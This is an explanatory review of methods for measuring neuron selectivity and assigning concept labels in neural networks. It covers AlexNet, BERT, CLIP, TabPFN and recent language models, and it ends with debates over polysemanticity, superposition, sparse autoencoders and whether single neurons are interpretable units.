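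*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026), a study of language models, uses average precision, which approximates the area under that curve. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each sentence that expresses the concept, when sentences are ranked by the neuron's response. A neuron with no selectivity scores about the base rate, so a score of 0.3 would be high for a concept found in one sentence in a thousand but about chance for one found in a third of them.

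### Networks that learned without labels

AlexNet was trained with category names, including "Monarch", while the network with the cat neuron was not. The formulas apply to both because they need labels only for the test images, and a category's rarity affects false alarms in the same way. However, scores measured in one network may not hold for the other.

Training without labels may not produce fewer selective neurons. In the 2018 experiments by Gale and colleagues, far fewer hidden neurons were strictly selective when the small networks had one output neuron for each category, as AlexNet does, than when each category corresponded to a pattern across 50 outputs. Gale and colleagues suggest that a network needs only a few such neurons, and that the output layer with one neuron per category already provided them. However, these networks also learned from categories, so the result does not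 show what happens without labels.

Bau and colleagues provide a more direct example, a network that learned to generate pictures of kitchens from unlabelled photographs. By applying a threshold to one neuron's activation, they could predict with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether a generated picture would contain a large window. That score is close to the cat neuron's, but this neuron is active before the picture exists and helps produce the window rather than detect it.

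Larger models may also differ from AlexNet. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared language and vision models of up to 30 billion parameters, many of them trained without category labels. Two neurons in separately trained models counted as matched if each was the other's closest match, measured by the correlation of their activations on the same inputs. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many matched ones, so their share would fall by more than half. The matched neurons became more selective in larger models, while the unmatched neurons, a growing majority, remained less selective. An average over a whole layer could therefore hide a small group of very selective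 neurons.

### Saliency and selectivity in a model for tables

Two papers from 2026 define selectivity using mutual information, which measures how much information a neuron's activation provides about a concept. Both examine TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, Knauer and Rodner (2026) used it to predict four outcomes from hospital emergency records, such as admission to hospital or transfer to intensive care. Their concepts were diagnosis codes, which were not among the outcomes it predicted. The codes ranged from 24 broad groups to 5,684 specific diagnoses.

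They define two scores for each pair of neuron i and concept j:

saliency(i, j) = −log(share of neurons with at least as much information about j as neuron i has)

selectivity(i, j) = saliency(i, j) / (sum of neuron i's saliencies for all concepts)

Saliency here describes a neuron's relation to a concept, not how conspicuous something is in the data. It depends only on the neuron's rank. The examined layers of TabPFN had 2,304 neurons, so the most informative neuron for any concept scores log 2,304, or 7.74, even if it carries very little information about that concept. A neuron ranked fifth scores 6.13.

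To test for significance, Knauer and Rodner calculated how often such scores would arise if no neuron favoured any concept. With C concepts, the chance of a selectivity of at least s would be (1 − s)^(C − 1), which they corrected for the large number of pairs they had searched. For each outcome, they tested the pair with the best combination of the two scores. Two of the four pairs were significant, one with a neuron associated with congenital malformations (selectivity 0.73) and one with a neuron associated with transport accidents (0.62). The other two had selectivities of 0.53 and 0.30. They conclude that they found some moderately selective neurons but no grandmother cells.

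Their test assumes that scores are independent across neurons and across concepts. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since neurons share layers and specific diagnoses belong to broader groups. It is also unclear what the accident neuron responds to. Among accident patients, the inputs most informative about its activation were recent hospital stays, oxygen levels and the urgency assigned on arrival. Knauer and Rodner suggest that it may combine signs of a chest injury, but a neuron that responded to urgent cases in general could produce a similar pattern.

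*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) revised both measures for an interactive tool for finding selective neurons. Saliency became the mutual information itself, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a neuron no longer scores highly just for outranking others. Selectivity became the share of a neuron's total saliency that belongs to one concept. The paper also replaced the significance formula with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the diagnoses among patients and counts how often the shuffled data give a score at least as high as the real one. The test keeps each patient's diagnoses together, which preserves the relationships between them.

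They applied these measures to a newer version of TabPFN and left out specific and intermediate codes with fewer than 100 cases. Less than 1 per cent of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for any concept. The best pairs involved conditions such as depression, heart failure and obesity, but not congenital malformations or transport accidents. The model, the selection of patients and the measures had all changed, so it is unclear why the earlier pairs did not reappear.

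Selectivity scores in both papers also depend on the list of concepts. A neuron equally informative about every concept would score about 4 per cent on a list of 24 and 0.3 per cent on the 354 specific diagnoses that remained in the second study. Concepts missing from the list do not affect the scores, so a neuron that mainly responded to a patient's age could still appear selective for a disease common in old people.

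## How a neuron is given a concept label

Researchers must choose a category before they can calculate a selectivity score, and even if the score is high, another category might fit the neuron better. With AlexNet, they could test each category in ImageNet's list. Unlabelled training data has no such list, so researchers need another way to propose a label for each neuron. They can examine the inputs that activate the neuron most, compute an artificial input that activates it strongly, compare its response with regions that people have outlined in photographs, or have a language model write a description.

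### Reading the top-activating examples

The simplest method is to run a dataset through the network, sort the inputs by the neuron's activation and look for something the top ten or so have in common. As with the Monarch neuron, these top-activating examples can suggest a label but cannot show how broad it should be. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary neuron and six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only for the dogs and the cat.

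| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The pictures that activate the neuron fit "pet" and "animal" equally well, so they are not enough to choose between the two labels. Intersection over union is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. It is higher for "pet" only because the denominator for "animal" also includes the animals that left the neuron inactive.

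The examples also depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how badly this dependence can mislead. BERT is a language model that Google trained on unlabelled text, largely by having it fill in missing words. Its final layer turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, each of which Bolukbasi and colleagues treated as a neuron. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions posted on Quora, Wikipedia passages chosen for a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

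On the Quora questions, neuron 221 looked like a detector for song titles. Its top examples asked about the meaning of Eric Clapton's "Angel", Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill" and Tears for Fears' "Mad World". On the question-answering passages, its top examples were sentences that began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, its top examples described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase.

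To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained a neuron's top examples, the top examples for a random direction, or random sentences. A random direction is a weighted sum of all 768 numbers with randomly chosen weights. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random sentences.

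| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random sentences rarely showed a pattern, so the annotators were not just imagining the patterns they found. But the patterns were no more common for neurons than for arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and they did not carry over from one collection to the next. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

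### Why the BERT patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes, one of which is that the collections differ greatly from each other. A simple linear classifier could identify which collection most sentences came from using the 768 numbers, so each collection occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along a given direction will therefore be about different things in each collection.

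That explains why the pattern changes, but not why there is a pattern at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the pattern to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences at the far end of a direction are often close neighbours, so they resemble each other whichever direction the researcher picks. To test this, they compared the distances among top examples with the distances from those examples to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more where annotators had found a pattern (0.026) than where they had not (0.010). The difference was statistically clear, but both figures are close to zero on a scale that runs to 1, so other explanations remain possible.

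Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. The most distant 1 per cent of the Quora questions filled 48 per cent of the places among the top examples, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 10 per cent.

The third cause is the annotators. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some of the patterns may depend more on who is annotating than on the sentences.

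The paper also distinguishes three ways in which a model can arrange a concept such as mathematics:

- **Global concept.** Moving in a certain direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
- **Dataset-level concept.** Such a direction exists, but only within the region that one collection occupies.
- **Local concept.** Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

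Calling a neuron a "mathematics neuron" without qualification implies a global concept. To look for such concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. This happened within a single collection for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs, against 1.7 per cent by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, far more than chance would produce if the collections were independent. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions. But the words that most often showed this pattern were common ones such as "can", "is" and "she", whereas the annotators had mostly named topics and sentence types.

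These results may not apply to every kind of neuron. The 768 numbers are the layer's outputs, and BERT does not apply the function f to each of them separately, as it does for the neurons inside its layers. There may therefore be less reason for concepts to correspond to these outputs than to ordinary neurons.

One remedy is to use more varied text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, drew examples from the Pile, a mixture of code, books, academic writing and other text, and checked that each set of top examples came from at least two of its parts. They also chose neurons whose outgoing weights favour one next word, which they expected to behave more consistently. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

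### Computing an artificial input

Activation maximisation removes the dependence on a set of examples. The researcher keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the input x that gives the highest activation:

x* = argmaxₓ φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the neuron's activation for input x. The search starts from an image, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes the pixels to increase it, and repeats. Le and colleagues computed such images for their face and cat neurons.

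Changing pixels freely usually produces noise that people can't interpret. Gale and colleagues therefore used a second network that generates images from a list of 4,096 numbers, and searched for lists that produced realistic, varied images that strongly activated the neuron. These images are easier to recognise, but some of what people recognise in them may come from the generator.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the image depends heavily on the starting point, the exact goal of the search and chance. In his example, different runs for the same neuron produced what look like cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees. He adds that people tend to see familiar concepts in ambiguous pictures, and that the image shows nothing about what the network uses the neuron for.

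Gale and colleagues tested how often people recognise anything in such images. They generated 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet neurons and showed each neuron's images as a panel to five or six volunteers. The volunteers decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it. A shared colour, shape or texture did not count.

| AlexNet layer | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" | Names that matched the category of the neuron's top photograph |
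|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 (hidden) | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 (hidden) | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

The last column covers only neurons with at least 80 per cent "yes" answers. Conv5 had just 11 of these, so its figure of 34.1 per cent is very uncertain. The methods disagreed on one of them, conv5.183. The volunteers named dogs as its concept, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the neuron's mean activation was highest for monitors.

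The output layer provides a check on the method, because training assigned a category to every neuron in it. Volunteers agreed that they saw an object for only 59 per cent of these neurons. A neuron can therefore have a clear category without producing recognisable images, so the figures of 3 or 4 per cent for hidden neurons probably understate how many respond to objects. Those figures also leave out neurons that respond to textures or colours. Even so, the gap between the output and hidden layers is far too large to be explained by neurons the method missed, unless it works much worse on hidden layers.

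### CLIP's neurons for pictures and words

The best-known evidence that a neuron's label can hold across very different inputs comes from CLIP, an image network that OpenAI released in 2021. Goh, Olah and colleagues examined it in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), using top-activating examples and activation maximisation. One neuron in its next-to-last layer responds to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, comics and drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider". For comparison, they show a neuron from an older image network that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them. They did not find an exact Jennifer Aniston neuron, but they found one for *Friends*, the television series she starred in, and it responds to her.

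A photograph of Spider-Man and the word "spider" have almost no visual features in common, so a shared shape or texture cannot explain why the neuron responds to both. BERT's neuron 221 lacked this kind of consistency. It is still unclear how broad the label should be. "Spider-Man" is too narrow because the neuron also responds to ordinary spiders, and the examples cannot show how many other things activate it.

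In its announcement, OpenAI described most of the neurons in this version of CLIP as "readily interpretable", but it gave no measure like that of Gale and colleagues. It also reported that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the information is spread over many neurons, which would mean that a network can distinguish a category without having a neuron that can be labelled with it.

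Top examples can also be a poor guide to what a neuron responds to when it is less active. For a few of CLIP's neurons, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to see what the neuron responded to at each level of activation. Goh and colleagues report that he sometimes found "a distinct regime change between medium and strong activations".

CLIP learned to match images with their captions, which often name what the picture shows, so its training data were not strictly unlabelled. If many captions contained the word "Spider-Man", training rewarded the network for treating a photograph and a drawing of him alike. Le and colleagues trained their network on images alone, so captions could not have shaped its neurons' responses.

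### Network dissection

Network dissection compares a neuron's response with a fixed list of concepts instead of asking people what they see. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined several collections of photographs in which people had marked where each object, part or material appears. They added whole-image labels for scenes and textures, and computer-generated labels for colours. The resulting dataset, Broden, covers more than a thousand concepts.

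The method applies to image networks that compute a neuron's response at every position in the image, and it works as follows:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold.
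4. Compare these regions with the marked regions for each concept, using intersection over union (IoU).

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the region of image x where neuron k's activation is above its threshold, L(x) is the region marked with concept c, and the vertical bars mean area. The sums run over the images that have labels of the same kind as c. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

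Freiesleben calls that threshold surprisingly low and points out that Bau and colleagues do not justify it. Even their best examples have an IoU of only about 0.3. In the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of the neurons passed the threshold for any concept, and as many as 37 neurons were linked to "airplane".

A worked example supports part of this complaint. Suppose that, in the images compared, a concept and the neuron's active region each cover 0.5 per cent of the area. The neuron needs only about 8 per cent of its active region to fall on the concept to reach an IoU of 0.04. That is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance, but the other 92 per cent of the region lies outside the concept. The fixed size of the active region also limits the maximum score. If the concept covers 5 per cent of the area, a neuron whose active region lies entirely within it will score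 only 0.10. A low IoU can therefore mean either that the neuron responds to other things or that it marks only a small part of a large object.

Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes how many neurons count as detectors but not how networks compare. The threshold matters more for the label of a single neuron. Gale and colleagues found no buses among the top pictures for the highest-rated bus neuron in one network.

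To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed paid raters the 15 image regions that most activated each neuron in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In conv5, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels written by people. The automatic labels did worse in the first layer, where the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns that early neurons respond to. The comparison slightly favours the human labels, since it included only neurons whose human label an earlier group of raters had accepted. Sometimes both labels seemed reasonable, as when the method labelled a neuron "crosswalk" and people labelled it "horizontal lines".

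Bau and colleagues also tested whether labels belong to single neurons in particular. They replaced the 256 activations in conv5 with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation Q:

r = Q f(x)

The rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it exactly, so the network can still classify images just as well. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. If concepts were equally easy to find in any direction, the number should have stayed about the same.

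This result seems to contradict the BERT study, in which random directions produced as many patterns as neurons. Either of two differences could explain the opposite results. The BERT annotators accepted any pattern they could see in ten sentences, while network dissection requires a match with a concept on a list. The activations in conv5 also come from neurons that each have their own function f.

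The same study compared versions of AlexNet trained with and without category names. The networks trained without category names learned from tasks such as colouring black-and-white pictures, putting the pieces of an image back in place, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. Their detectors also depended on the task. The network trained on sound had some detectors for people and cars, which make noise, and the one trained on black-and-white pictures had almost none for colours. This suggests that unlabelled data can produce object detectors when recognising objects helps with the training task, although these networks were small by later standards.

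Network dissection can only assign labels from its list of concepts. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes later methods with more flexible labels. Some combine concepts, as in "cat OR dog", and one divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and labels each separately. Others use weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". These methods are better suited to neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but most still need a list of concepts to combine.

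### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can describe a neuron without a preset list of concepts. Steven Bills and colleagues introduced this method for neurons in language models in 2023. One model reads the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and writes a description. A second model, the simulator, uses only that description to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each word in a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

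The score depends on the choice of text. Bills and colleagues drew half of their passages from those that activated the neuron most and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this mix makes overly broad labels harder to detect. In their test with added wrong labels, the correlation fell for only about 60 per cent of neurons with the mix, compared with more than 99 per cent when all passages were chosen at random. The mix can miss a broad label such as "animals" for a dog neuron because the label fits all the top passages, and 25 random passages may not contain a single animal to count against it.

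Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-4 then used each description to predict whether the head would be active on ten new passages. Its mean score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. GPT-4 did better with particular phrases than with abstract patterns. Some heads were active when a passage repeated an earlier phrase, but the phrase was different each time, so GPT-4 gave explanations such as the passage being longer or more complex.

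Newer methods do better, though their scores are not directly comparable. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split each description into separate meanings and revised each one up to five times, keeping the version that best predicted activations on held-out text. They tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three language models. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the layer, which means the descriptions explained roughly 15 to 44 per cent of the variation in activation. Revision raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10.

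These figures probably overstate how well the descriptions would do on ordinary text. The held-out passages, like the others, activated the neuron strongly, so the test barely covers text that leaves it inactive. Liu and colleagues found an average of two to six meanings per neuron, but these were not always distinct. An earlier method had described one neuron as responding to the names of American towns such as Corvallis and Rolla, often in connection with a university. The three new descriptions were the word "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and any town in the world. Each description falls within the next, so the list does not show how broadly the neuron responds.

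A neuron can respond to several kinds of text even when its description scores highly on an automatic test. *DUNE* (2026) gives three examples from a small Gemma model, with descriptions that scored 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93. The neuron whose description scored 0.93 responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

The newest methods describe the activations of a whole layer at once. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises one of them, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns a layer's activations for an input into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activations match the originals closely, so nobody has to supply labels. The descriptions are informative, but they also contain false claims about the input, and training does not reduce how often these occur. In *Understanding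 Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased with training, while the descriptions became more useful for predicting what the model would do. Chen's alternative trains the describing model on how likely the real activations are given the description, rather than on how closely a single guess matches them. This kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details, but did not eliminate them.

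## Whether single neurons are the right place to look

All of these methods are meant to describe one neuron at a time, but researchers often find neurons that no short description fits, like the one in Gemma that responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. They call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. By 2023 many researchers had concluded that polysemantic neurons were too common for the neuron to be a useful unit, and they turned to features computed from many neurons at once. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early.

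### The cat-and-car neuron and superposition

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. It responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues published pictures of a neuron that responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), they took such cases as a sign that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

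A neuron that responds to both cats and cars can score well on a selectivity test for cats, especially if the test set contains few cars. But "cat" describes the neuron no better than "car" does, and the next layer would need input from other neurons to distinguish a picture of a cat from a picture of a car.

The superposition hypothesis offers a reason why training would produce such neurons. According to the hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across several of them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two neurons:

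red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The first number in each pair is the activation of neuron 1 and the second is the activation of neuron 2. The three directions are 120 degrees apart. A later layer can read off a colour by multiplying the two activations by that colour's pair of numbers, adding the products, and setting a negative sum to zero.

| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for red | Reading for green | Reading for blue |
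|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one colour is present, the later layer reads it exactly, even though neuron 1 gives the same output for green and blue. With two colours, each reading drops to half strength. With all three, the activations cancel, and the later layer cannot distinguish the result from no colour. The scheme therefore works only if few features are present at once. Few photographs show both a cat's face and the front of a car, so a network that used one neuron for both would rarely have to represent them together.

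*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports what its authors believed was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. Several neurons responded to a word pair such as "social security", but each also responded to unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than to the pair. The unrelated text differed for each neuron, so the neurons' combined activation stood out only for the pair.

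Most of the other evidence was indirect. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), small artificial networks developed polysemantic neurons, some of them in the same layer as neurons with a single meaning. The argument that real networks do the same relies on similarities between them and the small networks. InceptionV1, for instance, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, and neurons in the first layers of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

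Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, however, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Suppose a network with two neurons stores cats as (0.7, 0.7) and cars as (0.7, −0.7). Neuron 1 responds equally to both. Yet the network has as many neurons as features, and the two directions are at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the other. Polysemantic neurons also appear in small networks with spare capacity. A cat-and-car neuron is therefore weak evidence that InceptionV1 had too few neurons for its features.

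### How sparse autoencoders look for features

If a network spreads its features over many neurons, researchers who examine one neuron at a time will miss them. They can instead train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activations. It takes the list of activations x, computes a longer list h, and tries to rebuild x from h:

h = g(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec h + b

Here g is a fixed function, such as the one that sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights W_enc and W_dec and the constants b and c to make x̂ close to x while keeping only a few elements of h active. Each column of W_dec is a candidate feature direction, as *Methodological disaster zone* explains, and the elements of h show which features are active and how strongly.

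In the colour example, an autoencoder whose three columns point in the three colour directions can rebuild any single colour with one active element. If its columns pointed along the axes of the two neurons, rebuilding green would take two active elements. Training the autoencoder to use few active elements therefore favours the colour directions, even without colour labels.

The features an autoencoder learns come without labels. Researchers label them with the same methods they use for neurons, mainly by looking at the examples that activate them most, and run into the same difficulties. Autoencoders can also produce features that look meaningful even when the activations come from an untrained network.

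The results that did most to turn researchers away from neurons came in 2023. Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a small one-layer language model and had a person score both neurons and learned features on a 14-point rubric. The median learned feature scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that a 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. Cammarata also started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons. By that project's most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable.

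### Circuits made of neurons

The first major challenge of 2026 to this view came from Arora, Wu and colleagues. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they asked how many parts of a language model are needed to account for a given behaviour. A set of parts that accounts for a behaviour is called a circuit. Their challenge did not depend on anyone describing a neuron.

Most neurons in a language model are in blocks called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each block multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's output vector, a fixed list of numbers, and adds up the results. It then adds this sum to the residual stream, a running total that all later layers take as input.

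The behaviour was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". Arora and colleagues ranked the model's neurons by their estimated effect on that preference, using 300 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average activation, and checked the result on 40 new pairs:

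faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one when only the named parts are left intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. If the experimenters instead switch off the circuit and leave the rest intact, they call the same ratio completeness, and it should fall to 0.

With about 200 neurons, both scores were close to perfect, so neurons did as well as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Arora and colleagues attribute the earlier impression that neurons do worse to two choices. First, previous comparisons used the block's summed output instead of its neurons' activations. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller. This may be because the model does not apply the function f to each element of the summed output, which was also true of the numbers in the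 BERT study. Second, previous comparisons used a worse method to estimate each neuron's effect, and a better one closed the remaining gap.

This result concerns what the network uses, which top-activating examples cannot show. But it is narrow, because the sentence pairs differ only in one property with two possible values, and the comparison leaves out everything the two sentences share. A small circuit can also consist of neurons that nobody can describe. A second experiment goes further, using questions that require the model to work out a city's state and then the state's capital. Small groups of neurons corresponded to the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. The unit in this experiment is a small group of neurons, which is between one neuron per concept and features spread over a whole layer.

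Some learned features may correspond to single neurons. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input rather than to reconstruct a list of activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features match single neurons and track their activations. The strongest neuron activations explained most of the block's computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoder's. The features that matched no neuron varied when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, which suggests that some of them come from the transcoder rather than the model. But they also included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron captured.

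### A V shape in place of a cat

Cammarata helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous and now argues that he and his colleagues misread it. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) summarizes his essay, in which he argues that the neuron, number 55 in layer 4e, responds to V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat all activate it. Round faces, balls and wheels reduce its activation.

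Cammarata's team blames the earlier interpretation on activation maximisation, which searches for the input that activates a neuron most strongly. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that this search tends to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron responds to. The team therefore kept the search close to the activations that real images produce. They also looked for inputs that make the neuron's sum as negative as possible.

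The flames and water jets are the most persuasive evidence, because the label "cats and cars" would not predict them. A convincing case would also need pictures that separate the two labels, such as cats seen from an angle that hides the V, and a count of how often the neuron responds to each kind of picture. The round objects are weaker evidence than they seem, because InceptionV1 replaces a negative sum with zero, so later layers receive the same zero for a wheel as for anything else that doesn't activate the neuron.

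If the new reading is right, the neuron responds to a V shape, which makes it easier to understand and less closely tied to cats. A researcher who found it using a test set of cat faces and assorted distractors would have called it a cat neuron, naming it after something that often appears with the V shape.

Cammarata makes a similar argument about the example he and Olah used to introduce superposition. In 2019 they found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination. Cammarata now writes that nothing in the network does this. He says that ablation and tracing signals through the network support a different account, in which the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, as dogs in ImageNet often do. He knows of no other published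 circuit of the kind they thought they had found.

He also tested what happens when neurons are scarce. His team shrank one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons covered a broader category, rather than responding to a mix of unrelated features as we would expect if scarcity forced such features together. One "curves and rings" neuron, for example, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. The result counts against the idea that every shortage leads to superposition. It is weaker evidence about rare features, because superposition works only when few features are present at once, and curves are very common in photographs.

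Cammarata attributes the incoherence of InceptionV1's last layer to the network's design. He reports that in a version with the same size and training data but a more modern architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata's most quoted estimate is that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

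A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in models of this kind multiply two weighted sums of their input x:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can have a large activation of either sign. Later layers can distinguish the two signs because a negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector instead of adding it.

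Neurons look more selective when their positive and negative poles are counted separately than when each neuron is counted as a whole. A neuron that responded to cats with positive activations and to tax law with negative ones would count as two selective poles. If every neuron were like that, 100 per cent of poles would respond to a single concept, even though no neuron would.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation the researcher includes. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the *Titanic*, but it also responds more weakly to text about other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says the percentage changes with this cut-off and with what counts as "one thing", and he advises against relying on any single score. In small samples restricted to strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

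He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to additional, related inputs as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would think it was polysemantic.

The explanation is too easy to apply after the fact, since a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Researchers can test it by saving copies of the model during training and checking whether the responses appeared in the proposed order. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has looked. Even so, "related" is a weaker standard than the one applied to a cat neuron. The "iy" neuron's history makes sense, but its activation does not indicate to later layers which of the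 three inputs occurred.

### From what makes a neuron fire to what its firing does

The technical papers that followed in November 2026 mostly examine what the rest of the model does with a neuron's activation, rather than whether the neuron's inputs belong together.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They group the neuron's activations into modes according to these connections. In the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far greater effects than the rest. One neuron related mainly to Colorado also had a rare "tornado" mode. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

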